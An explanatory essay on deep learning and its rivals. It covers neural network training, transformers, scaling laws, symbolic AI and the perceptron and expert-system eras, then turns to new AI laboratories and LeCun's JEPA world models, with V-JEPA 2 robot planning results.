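# Deep learning and its rivals: how competing research bets in AI affect progress and safety

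## What deep learning is and what counts as an alternative

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which researchers train neural networks on large amounts of data. A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers. Chatbots, image generators, speech recognisers and translation programs use deep learning. Symbolic AI, an older tradition, uses rules and logic that a person can read. It led the field from the mid-1950s until the mid-1990s.

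Since about 2024, researchers who think today's AI systems lack something essential have been founding companies to supply it. The venture capital firm Radical Ventures, which has invested in several of them, counted more than 40 in 2026 and put their combined funding at over $40 billion. Many of the founders describe their work as an alternative to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Whether such a company has left deep learning or only changed it depends on what deep learning consists of.

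### Neural networks and gradient descent

A neural network takes numbers as input and produces numbers as output. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output might be the probability that the photograph shows a cat. The network computes its output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters), adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, such as turning every negative result into zero. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. *Deep learning* (2015), a review article in *Nature*, defines the field as the use of models with multiple processing layers to learn representations of data at multiple levels of abstraction.

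Training sets the weights automatically, in a loop that the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides into a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the network computes an answer to a training example, and a loss function expresses the gap between that answer and the right one as a single number, the loss. In the backward pass, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the loop starts again.

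A network with one weight can show the arithmetic. If the network multiplies any input *x* by a weight *w*, and the training example pairs the input 2 with the answer 6, the ideal weight is 3. If *w* starts at 1, the network outputs 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is −16, so raising *w* will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, gradient descent adds 0.8 to the weight, making it 1.8, and the error drops to 5.76. A second step raises the weight to 2.28 and reduces the error to about 2.07. Training a large network applies the same procedure to billions of weights at once.

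The loss has to change smoothly as the weights change, or there is no slope to go down. A low loss on the training examples doesn't by itself show that the network will do well on new ones, since a network with enough weights can fit the noise in its data along with the signal. Developers therefore test it on examples that weren't used in training.

In supervised learning, people label the examples with the right answers. In self-supervised learning, the answers come from the data itself, as when a network has to guess a word that the developers have hidden. Reinforcement learning uses no list of answers. The system acts, receives a reward for good outcomes, and adjusts to collect more reward. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, it is usually easier to judge whether an output is good than to write a good one.

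### Transformers and large language models

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones ("highest" might become "high" and "est"). The probability of a whole passage is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on, so a model that predicts the next token well is also a good model of the whole passage. Published text can serve as training examples without anyone having to label it, because the text itself supplies the next token.

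Until 2017 the leading networks for language read a text in order, and each step had to wait for the one before. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the waiting with a design they named the transformer. Its central operation is attention. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the average of the values under those weights:

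$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that makes the weights add up to one. In "the cup fell off the table and it broke", a trained network can give "cup" a large weight when it processes "it". Gradient descent produces this link without anyone programming it, because the link lowers the loss.

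Attention's advantage was largely that it made better use of hardware. A network that reads tokens in order needs a successive step for each one, while attention processes all positions of a training text in a constant number of steps. That suits graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger translation model in three and a half days on eight GPUs, and it beat the best earlier systems with a small fraction of the training computation.

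A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, now almost always a transformer, that developers first train to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They then train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning. The term's meaning has been shifting, and Van Duijn and colleagues also use it for any large transformer-based model that processes code, images or tool commands. The narrower sense is the one that matters for comparing approaches, because most critics of LLMs object to the training on text.

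### The scaling idea

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University measured how the loss of a language model depends on its size, its data and the computing power spent on training it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion weights, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along a smooth curve. When data was plentiful and only the number of weights $N$ held the model back, the fit was

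$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N_c$ is a constant. Each doubling of $N$ multiplies the loss by 0.95. The shape of the network hardly mattered: a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. On kinds of text that the models had not trained on, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and otherwise improved in step.

These gains are slow. By the same formula, halving the loss through size alone would take a model about 9,000 times as large. The corresponding exponent for computing power (0.050) implies that halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing power. The curve was valuable to companies because they could train small models, draw the line and estimate what a large model would achieve before paying for it.

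However, the curve is a fit to measurements, and the advice based on it has already changed once. Under the 2020 formulas, ten times the computing power calls for a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on about 1.9 times as much data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported on more than 400 training runs and concluded that model size and data should grow equally, so the same increase in computing power would make each about 3.2 times as large. The test case was Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. It outperformed the 280-billion-weight Gopher with the same amount of computing power because it was trained on four times as much data.

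No one has fully explained the curve's shape, either. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) warns that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without fully explaining what causes it. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually, since the loss cannot reach zero.

People often use "scaling" to mean both a measurement and a bet, without distinguishing them. The measurement is that next-token loss falls predictably. The bet, which Radical Ventures attributes to OpenAI's early years, is that large enough networks with enough data will acquire abilities that smaller, more carefully designed systems never will. A person can accept all the data in the 2020 study without taking the bet, or be fully committed to deep learning and still think that LLMs are the wrong thing to scale.

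### Symbolic AI

A symbolic system stores what it knows in statements that a person can read, and reaches conclusions by logic or search. A tiny one might contain two facts and a rule:

- Ana is a parent of Ben.
- Ben is a parent of Carla.
- If X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z.

When asked for Carla's grandparents, the program searches for people who fit the rule, finds Ana, Ben and Carla, and answers "Ana". It needs no training. The rule holds for every family, and if the answer is wrong, someone can find the faulty line and correct it. A neural network could learn the same relation from thousands of family trees, but its knowledge would be spread across all its weights, with no guarantee of the right answer for an unusual family. But someone had to write the program's rule, and nobody has managed to write rules of this kind that reliably identify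 a cat in a photograph.

Symbolic systems can learn too. In program synthesis, a computer searches for a short program that reproduces given examples. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* describes several ways to search. Enumeration builds candidate programs from the grammar of a small programming language and discards those that provably cannot work. Genetic programming keeps a pool of candidates and repeatedly mutates and recombines them. A third method translates the task into one large logical constraint and passes it to a solver. All of these methods struggle because the number of possible programs grows very rapidly with program length. Gradient descent usually doesn't help, because a program that branches between "yes" and "no" has no smooth slope to follow.

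### The parts of a research approach

A research approach is a shared set of choices, and it helps to take them one at a time.

| Part | The choice | In an LLM | In the family program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | The form that knowledge takes inside the system | Weights of a transformer | Readable facts and rules |
| Learning procedure | How knowledge gets in | Gradient descent | None: a person types it |
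| Training objective | What counts as improvement | Predicting the next token, later earning reward | None |
| Data | What the system learns from | Text and code, later example answers and tasks with a reward | None |
| Hardware | The machines that run it | Large clusters of GPUs | Any ordinary processor |

Zhao describes deep learning as a coupled system, in which the representation, the course of training and the solution that training selects all depend on one another. There are also practical ties. Next-token prediction is attractive because text is abundant, and the transformer spread in part because it uses GPUs efficiently. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, which comes to about 420 billion operations per token for a model the size of Chinchilla. Researchers who want to change the representation may therefore also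 need different data and different chips.

Only two of these parts, the representation and the learning procedure, define deep learning. The objective and the data have varied from the start. The network behind the 2012 breakthrough in image classification learned from images that people had labelled by hand, not by predicting text, and people called it deep learning then and still do. Changing only the objective or the data therefore does not make a method an alternative to deep learning.

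### Three grades of departure

On this basis, proposed alternatives differ by how much of deep learning they keep.

Grade (a) is a change within deep learning. Researchers keep neural networks and gradient descent but change the objective, the data or how the layers connect.

Grade (b) is a hybrid system, also called neurosymbolic. A neural network does part of the work, and symbolic search, logic or programs do another part. Developers may combine the two in the finished system or in the process that produces it.

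Grade (c) is a replacement, meaning the system either doesn't use neural networks or trains them with a method other than gradient descent. Examples include program synthesis by plain enumeration and a neural network whose weights come from random mutation and selection.

Some well-known systems are awkward to place, and they make a fair test of the definitions.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, was a hybrid that used neural networks to judge positions and a tree search to try out sequences of moves.

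An LLM on its own is ordinary deep learning, but a system in which an LLM writes a program, runs it and uses the result is another hybrid. Chaudhuri counts such programming agents as a case of neurosymbolic program synthesis.

An energy-based model gives each candidate answer a score, called its "energy", and the system searches for the candidate with the best score. If the scorer is a neural network trained by gradient descent, the approach is still deep learning, however different its output looks from a chatbot's.

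A world model predicts how an environment changes, including after an action. When it is a neural network that learns by gradient descent from video, it also falls under grade (a), since only the data and the thing it predicts are new. (A physics simulator that engineers write by hand is a world model as well, and has no deep learning in it.)

Another case shows why the definition of a hybrid has to include how a system was made. Chaudhuri reports a program that decides from tracking data whether two laboratory mice are sniffing each other. It classifies them as sniffing if they are close together, or if their accelerations differ little. The program contains no neural network, but the method that found it, called NEAR, uses them in its search. NEAR builds programs piece by piece, fills the unfinished parts with small neural networks, and trains these by gradient descent to estimate which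 unfinished program is worth completing. That makes the approach a hybrid even though its product is purely symbolic. The rule was right 87 percent of the time, against 89 percent for a neural network. That is a small loss of accuracy for a classifier that fits in a sentence, though the task was narrow and people had picked the building blocks (distance, acceleration) in advance.

Programming agents are harder to classify. Van Duijn and colleagues describe any such agent as "LLM + Harness", where the harness is conventional code that prompts the model, calls outside tools and keeps track of the task. Taken literally, the definition of grade (b) then covers nearly every AI product that can run code. That seems too generous to hybrid systems, because in most of these products engineers added the tools to an existing network that had learned by gradient descent. But the tools can improve performance.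 Chaudhuri cites SWE-agent, which lets an LLM edit files and run tests in a software project, and which substantially outperformed the best language models working without such interaction. It is therefore sensible to specify whether each claim concerns the model or the system around it.

### "Not an LLM" and "not deep learning"

Radical Ventures sort the new laboratories by research direction, and most of the directions turn out to be changes within deep learning.

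Companies that build world models want to change the data and the training objective. They expect training on text to reach a limit, and think video, sensor readings and physical interaction will get past it. Companies betting on reinforcement learning say that LLMs only recombine what people already know, and want systems that learn from feedback in simulators. In modern reinforcement learning, the part that chooses actions is normally a neural network, and van Duijn and colleagues note that it is trained by backpropagation, as a supervised network is. Diffusion models for text produce a whole block at once and refine it in rounds, whereas an LLM writes one token at a time. The main argument for diffusion models is that they run faster on existing chips.

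Other directions are harder to grade from their names. Continual learning means that a model keeps updating its weights after release. The model is still a neural network, but the updates could come from gradient descent or another procedure. Recursive self-improvement means that models propose changes to their own design, which could in principle lead to any kind of system. "Energy-based" describes what a model computes but doesn't specify how its developers train it. Grading these directions requires looking at each company's technical work. An investor's overview is a weak guide, because a firm that has backed several of the laboratories gains if their ideas look like separate paradigms.

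"Not an LLM" and "not deep learning" are different claims that need different evidence. If LLMs kept failing to predict what happens when a stack of boxes tips over, and a network trained on video succeeded, that would be evidence for deep learning but against using text as the main source of training data. Evidence against deep learning itself would have to show a weakness that persists whatever the training objective and data, such as needing far more examples than a rival method on the same task.

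The complaints divide in the same way. Generating one token at a time is slow, and diffusion might fix that while still using neural networks. But Chaudhuri's complaint that neural networks are opaque and hard to trust applies to video world models as much as to chatbots, because both store what they have learned in billions of weights that nobody can read the way they would read a rule.

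## Earlier contests between approaches, 1958 to 2012

Neural networks were a minority interest for most of the period between the mid-1960s and 2012. Their comeback is the obvious precedent for anyone who backs an unpopular approach today. It could also be used to argue that the field was guilty of premature closure, meaning that researchers dropped neural networks before anyone knew their merits.

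The charge is fair only if two conditions hold. The research community must have dropped the approach so completely that funders stopped paying for it and students stopped learning it. The evidence at the time must also have left open whether the approach had merit. Whether it later succeeded doesn't matter, because people can reasonably bet against an approach that turns out to work.

In the sociology of science, "closure" means the end of a controversy. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, used the idea to explain how neural networks lost in the 1960s, and interviewed many of the people involved. He argues that scientists can in principle dispute any result forever, so a controversy ends when one side can no longer muster the allies and money to continue. On this view, the winners' better method can't explain the outcome, because the dispute was about which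 method was better. That would make it hard to call any closure premature. But several of the losers told him they had simply got stuck, which suggests a less sweeping conclusion.

### The perceptron

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron, a machine that learned to sort simple images. It had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Whenever the machine gave a wrong answer, a rule adjusted the weights. Rosenblatt proved that if any setting of the weights could do a task, the rule would find one after a finite number of corrections. The US Navy paid for the work and publicised it in 1958. The *New York Times* wrote that the Navy expected the computer to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence", as quoted by The Open University.

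Rosenblatt's proof says nothing about tasks for which no correct setting exists, and some of these are very simple. A single-layer perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, fires when

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights and $\theta$ is a threshold. With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it computes AND, firing only when both inputs are 1. But it cannot compute exclusive-or (XOR), which means firing when exactly one input is 1. To stay silent on (0, 0), it needs a threshold of at least 0. To fire on (1, 0) and on (0, 1), it needs each weight to exceed the threshold. The two weights added together then exceed the threshold as well, so the perceptron also fires on (1, 1), where it should be silent.

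Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit computes AND, and when it fires, it subtracts 2 from the output unit's total.

| Inputs | Sum | AND: is the sum above 1.5? | XOR: the right answer | Sum, less 2 if the extra unit fires | Is that above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | No | No | 0 | No |
| 0, 1 | 1 | No | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 1 | No | Yes | 1 | Yes |
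| 1, 1 | 2 | Yes | No | 0 | No |

Researchers knew this by 1961, when J. K. Hawkins used XOR as an example in a review and noted that networks with intermediate layers could compute any logical function. But nobody had a reliable way to train those layers. Rosenblatt included the problem in a list of fifteen open questions in 1962. He was more pessimistic about two others: how to separate a figure from its background, and how to recognise relations such as one shape being inside another.

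Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried training two layers with a rule of thumb: when the output was wrong, change the first-layer units that needed the smallest adjustment. This worked in small experiments, but the group never found a general method. "I couldn't imagine anything to do it," Widrow told Olazaran. By the mid-1960s he had moved on to antennas and signal filters, where his single-layer learning rule was working well. A third group, at the Stanford Research Institute, ran out of money for its neural network machine in 1966 and switched to robotics within symbolic AI.

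Meanwhile, Marvin Minsky, a founder of symbolic AI, and the mathematician Seymour Papert were at MIT studying what perceptrons could not do. Their motivation came partly from concern over how money was being spent. Papert later acknowledged "some hostility" behind the research, and said that practical projects based on such networks had been wasting funds and effort.

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, went well beyond XOR. They considered parity, which is whether the number of lit points in an image is odd. (XOR is parity for two points.) A single-layer perceptron can compute parity only if it has detector units that each take input from every point in the image, which defeats the purpose of building a decision out of many small local measurements. A comment posted online under Minsky's name calls this result fairly trivial and cites a deeper one about topological features, such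 as whether a figure is all in one piece. Recognising these features requires either one unit that takes input from the entire image or an exponentially large number of units that each cover less of it.

All of these theorems are about networks with one layer of adjustable weights. For deeper networks, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension would be "sterile", and they invited others to confirm or reject it. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that they had treated a provisional model as the final one, and that the perceptron's potential was still mostly unexplored. He was right that they had not refuted deeper networks, but he couldn't show how to train one.

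The perceptron's funding had begun to shrink before the book came out, though people often credit the book with ending it. Marvin Denicoff, who worked on AI funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt was failing to attract more money well before 1969. Denicoff's office could offer grants of $40,000 or $50,000. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI. Rosenblatt was offering basic science just as military funders were starting to ask for applications. The Mansfield Amendment, attached to the Pentagon's 1970 budget, made direct military relevance a condition of support. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Navy office, thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

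I would separate two decisions here, except that the people involved mostly didn't.

Refusing to fund bigger single-layer machines was reasonable, because the theorems were correct and two of the three main groups had already given up. But abandoning neural networks altogether was premature closure, because it rested on a guess about deeper networks. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the broader reading of the book to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own system for allocating resources. The closure then reinforced itself. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two other founders of symbolic AI, cited the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. The most widely adopted AI textbook of the period never mentioned neural networks, and a rival textbook from 1983 dismissed them in two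 sentences.

A general shortage of money may not explain this treatment. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that the AI research community grew steadily through the 1970s, though other histories date a slump to those years.

### Expert systems

Companies tried symbolic AI on a large scale in the 1980s, in the form of expert systems. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, which a separate program called an inference engine applies. A rule for assembling computers might be "if the order includes a disk drive but no controller, add a controller." The engine can work forwards from the facts of a case, drawing conclusions until no more rules apply. It can also work backwards from a question, looking for rules that would answer it and then for the facts those rules require.

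Because the rules were separate from the engine, developers could reuse the engine. Researchers at Stanford took Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, and removed its medical rules, leaving a general-purpose "shell" called Emycin. Filling a shell with new rules was slow, as *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM describes. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed experts, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer traced it back through the chain of rules and asked the expert what to change. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor most closely associated with the method, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a skilled professional.

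XCON, the standard success story for expert systems, turned customers' requirements for VAX computers into factory specifications. It started with 480 rules. Its owner, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985. Start-ups sold shells, consulting and workstations designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI, and the American and Japanese governments paid for large research programmes.

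People had to update an expert system's rules by hand when the world they described changed, because the system couldn't learn the change from examples. When a company brought out a new product, someone had to find every rule it affected, and a rule added for one case could fire unexpectedly in another. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Even at $200,000 each, a deliberately high guess for the period, they would have cost about $12 million a year, so DEC could afford them if its savings claim was anywhere near correct. Few other companies could afford such a staff, especially since a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

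Senator notes that expert systems also became unreliable at the edges of what their rules covered, and that they often automated only a small part of a professional's job. Doctors, for example, spend little of their time on diagnosis. Customers did not want shells without knowledge in them, because acquiring the knowledge was the main expense. The special workstations lost to cheaper general-purpose ones. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999.

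Companies had tried expert systems on real work for years and lost interest once they understood the costs, so they did not abandon the approach too early. If anything, the mistake was to commit so much money before anyone knew what maintenance would involve. Rule-based software survived in databases, network security and what vendors now called "business logic".

A defender of symbolic AI could object that narrow rule sets were a poor test, since the systems failed for lack of common sense. Doug Lenat's Cyc project tried to supply that common sense by writing down everyday knowledge by hand, a job he estimated at 2,000 person-years. Four decades after it began, Cyc has 30 million rules, but it has not learned the rest by reading, as Lenat hoped it would.

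### Neural networks in the minority

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* how backpropagation could train the intermediate layers that Widrow had been unable to train. Units in Widrow's 1960s machines either fired or didn't, so a slight change to a weight usually had no effect on the output, and there was no slope to follow. The 1986 networks used units that respond smoothly, which provided that slope.

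A network that learns XOR is small enough for a 1960s computer, so hardware doesn't explain the whole delay. Paul Werbos had already described the method in a 1974 doctoral thesis, which attracted little attention. His case is probably the best evidence that the earlier closure did harm, since few people were left in the field to notice the method when it appeared.

Backpropagation also lacked the kind of guarantee that Rosenblatt had proved for one layer. It can get stuck at weights that no small step will improve, even when much better ones exist. This is the complaint in the comment under Minsky's name. Researchers used backpropagation anyway because the results were good enough. At Bell Labs, a team that included Yann LeCun and later Yoshua Bengio trained networks to read handwritten digits, first on ZIP codes from the US Postal Service. By 1996, commercial cheque-reading machines used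 the technology.

Even so, many machine-learning researchers of the 1990s preferred the support vector machine. This method separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. When no straight boundary exists, it also uses combinations of the inputs. For instance, given the product $x_1x_2$ as a third input, it can compute XOR by firing when $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ is above 0.5. The product does the job of the extra unit in the perceptron example, but the designer supplies it by choosing a formula, whereas a neural network has to learn it. In return, training can't get stuck on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. Support vector machines also performed well on the modest datasets of the time, so it was reasonable to prefer them.

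The community did not drop neural networks completely either. Neural networks had their own conference from 1987 and a chapter in the standard AI textbook of 1995. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a programme led by Hinton, by then at the University of Toronto, which brought him together with LeCun, Bengio and others. *Deep learning*, a 2015 review by the three men, credits researchers the institute brought together with reviving interest around 2006. This is the participants' own account, but the funding did give a scattered minority a reason to keep meeting.

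Speech recognition began shifting to neural networks before image recognition did. In 2009 Hinton and two students took neural networks to Microsoft and, within months, matched a transcription system that the company had developed for over a decade. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered AlexNet, a neural network, in the ImageNet contest for recognising photographs. Its top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right label was not among its five best guesses, was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

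AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design LeCun had developed in the 1980s that applies the same small detectors all over an image. Two newer resources made the difference in scale possible. ImageNet supplied about 1.2 million labelled training photographs, and graphics processors supplied cheap parallel computing. AlexNet had some 60 million weights, more than 100,000 times as many as the Mark I. (The "hardware lottery" is a later name for the way available chips can favour one approach over another.)

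Researchers switched to deep networks quickly. Bo Li, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, recalled that she was combining neural networks and support vector machines in 2011, and that by 2012 all research was focused on deep networks (Gill 2023, *CCC at AAAS Panel Recap*). "All" is an exaggeration, but it suggests how the change felt to someone starting a career.

### The approaches that never won

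Like neural networks, statistical methods for processing language were unfashionable but succeeded once data became available. In the 1970s, when most language researchers thought computers needed encoded knowledge to process speech, a group at IBM trained a statistical model of which words tend to follow which. Much of the training text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case. By about 1992, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language processing.

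Many other approaches had no such success. In 1996 the philosopher Andy Clark listed symbolic AI, neural networks and artificial life as the three main approaches to AI. Artificial life covered robots that react to their surroundings without planning, programs that evolve by mutation and selection, and simulated organisms. Some of this work found uses, and a company co-founded by the roboticist Rodney Brooks sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners. But artificial life faded as a general approach to intelligence. Case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one, dominated the main American AI conference in 1990 but also faded. Judea Pearl won a Turing Award in 2011 for inventing Bayesian networks, which link beliefs by explicit probabilities, but they did not take over the field.

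Histories of AI are subject to survivorship bias. People retell the story of the perceptron because neural networks eventually won, and rarely tell the stories of approaches that stayed neglected. A few famous comebacks are therefore very weak evidence of whether the next neglected approach will succeed. Estimating its chances would require a list of neglected approaches drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out, and the histories don't provide one.

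The failures are hard to interpret too. An approach that never won might have been wrong, might have lacked money, or might still lack the data and machines it needs, as neural networks did in 1995. More funding in 1970 might have brought backpropagation forward by some years, but it could not have bought a million labelled photographs or a modern graphics processor. Denicoff told Olazaran that he had lost count of the researchers who insisted they would have succeeded with one more year or one more million dollars. Some may have been right, but he had to choose among them without knowing which ones were.

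## New laboratories that keep neural networks and change what they learn

Radical Ventures, which owns stakes in several of the new laboratories, including World Labs, gives the largest estimate, more than 40 companies with $40 billion between them. Independent counts are lower or less precise. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reports that *The Economist* counted 29 that had opened over two years and raised $23 billion in total. In Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*, researchers and investors put the number only "in the dozens".

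Much of the difference probably comes from which companies are counted. Radical Ventures' own breakdown attributes just $15 billion to new laboratories that pursue general intelligence, so the larger total presumably includes companies with narrower aims, such as biology or robotics. The money is also concentrated. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has reportedly raised $8 billion. New money was still arriving in December 2026, when the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* page relayed a *Financial Times* report that Radical Ventures had led a $1.2 billion first round for Discovery Loop, the company of former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean.

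These sums are not evidence that any of the technical ideas work. Radical Ventures expects most of the laboratories to fall short of the frontier and hopes that one success will pay for the rest. An investor who buys in at a valuation of $5 billion breaks even on average if the company has a 1 percent chance of becoming worth $500 billion, ignoring later dilution. Investors can therefore accept a high valuation even if they think the idea will almost certainly fail. By *The Economist*'s count, under 35 percent of the laboratories had released a commercial product, and just over half had published any code.

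The companies differ in what they think LLMs lack and how much they want to change. Flapping Airplanes and Ndea are exploring larger departures from deep learning than the others.

### AMI Labs and prediction without pixels

Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris. In March 2026 the company announced a first funding round of $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. It had 12 employees, according to DT Next's *Meta's former AI chief's startup valued at $3.5 bn*.

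LeCun argues that LLMs cannot plan because learning from text doesn't teach them what their actions would lead to. He told MIT Technology Review that the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by scaling up LLMs is "simply false", according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He wants AI systems to have a world model, which he defined in a podcast interview as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted in Fortune's *'Godmother of AI' and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots*, 2026).

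LeCun expects that training a network to predict the next frame of a video, much as LLMs are trained to predict the next word, will fail to produce a good world model because much of a frame is unpredictable. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), from a Meta project that LeCun took part in, contrasts the path of a moving object, which a model can learn to predict, with the exact position of every blade of grass. A network trained to predict every pixel will use much of its capacity on such unpredictable details.

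The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022, predicts a summary of the scene instead. It uses two networks. The encoder turns an image or a video clip into a long list of numbers, called a representation or embedding. The predictor takes the representation of what the system can see and outputs a representation of what it can't. The loss is the distance between this prediction and the actual representation of the missing part. V-JEPA 2 hides patches of a video and minimises

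$$\lVert P_\phi(m, E_\theta(x)) - E_{\bar\theta}(y) \rVert_1$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor, $x$ is the clip with patches missing, $y$ is the full clip, and $m$ marks where the missing patches were. The bars mean adding up the absolute differences. If the predictor outputs (2, 5, 1) and the actual representation is (3, 5, −1), the loss is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the predictor together to reduce it.

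V-JEPA 2's encoder is a transformer with up to a billion weights, trained on more than a million hours of internet video. It is ordinary deep learning except for what it is trained to predict.

### Collapse and its remedies

The new target creates a problem because the encoder helps to set the right answer, so it can make the task trivial. If it outputs (0, 0, 0) for every clip, the predictor can output (0, 0, 0) as well, and the loss is zero although neither network has learned anything. This failure, which researchers call collapse, can't happen when a network predicts pixels, because the video fixes the answer.

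V-JEPA 2 computes the target with a second copy of the encoder, marked $\bar\theta$ in the formula. Gradient descent doesn't update this copy, so it can't directly move the target towards the prediction. Instead, the copy's weights are a running average of the main encoder's past weights, which makes the target change slowly. This works in practice, but a constant output would still have a loss of zero.

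*CF-JEPA* (2026) lists three other remedies:

- DINO-WM uses an encoder that has already finished training and never updates it, so it cannot collapse.
- PLDM adds a penalty called VICReg, which rises when the numbers in the representation barely vary between examples or merely duplicate one another.
- LeWorldModel, a small system that *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced, adds a penalty called SIGReg. As *DSReg* (2026) explains, SIGReg pushes the representations towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) spread that is equally wide in every direction. A constant output is as far from that as possible.

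SIGReg also has some theory behind it. Suppose a few hidden variables, such as the position and speed of a ball, determine what a camera sees. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that prediction combined with SIGReg's Gaussian constraint can recover those variables from the images. The representation may mix them, so that its first number combines position and speed, but only by rotating them. Rotation leaves straight-line distances unchanged, and the paper proves that planning with such a representation can be optimal.

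However, the proof requires the hidden variables to follow a Gaussian distribution, and its converse shows that no other distribution works in the class of worlds considered. Many everyday variables aren't Gaussian. A cup is usually either upright or on its side, and a door is often either open or shut. A further proof shows that the guarantee weakens gradually when its conditions hold only approximately. This helps, but the theorem doesn't prove that JEPA will understand an everyday scene such as a kitchen.

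### How V-JEPA 2 moves a robot

A model trained only on videos hasn't learned what a robot's motors do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. Each action was seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The predictor learned to use the current representation and an action to predict the representation of the next frame, a quarter of a second later.

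To use the model, a person gives it a photograph of the desired result. Planning then works by search:

1. The encoder turns the goal photograph and the current camera image into representations.
2. The planner draws 800 random actions, and the predictor computes where each would lead.
3. The planner scores each action by the distance between the predicted representation and the goal's. It keeps the best ones and draws new candidates around them.
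4. After ten rounds of this, the robot carries out the resulting action, takes a new picture and starts again.

Like AlphaGo, this system has a search procedure outside the network. But the search samples numbers rather than manipulating symbols, and the system learned the effects of actions entirely through gradient descent, so the approach is still a change within deep learning.

The team tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, and compared it with two rivals, Octo and Cosmos. Octo learns by imitating demonstrations. It had trained on over a million of them before the team trained it further on the same collection of robot data. Cosmos plans by the same kind of search as the team's model but predicts the results with a video generator. The team tested Cosmos only in the second laboratory.

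| Task | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
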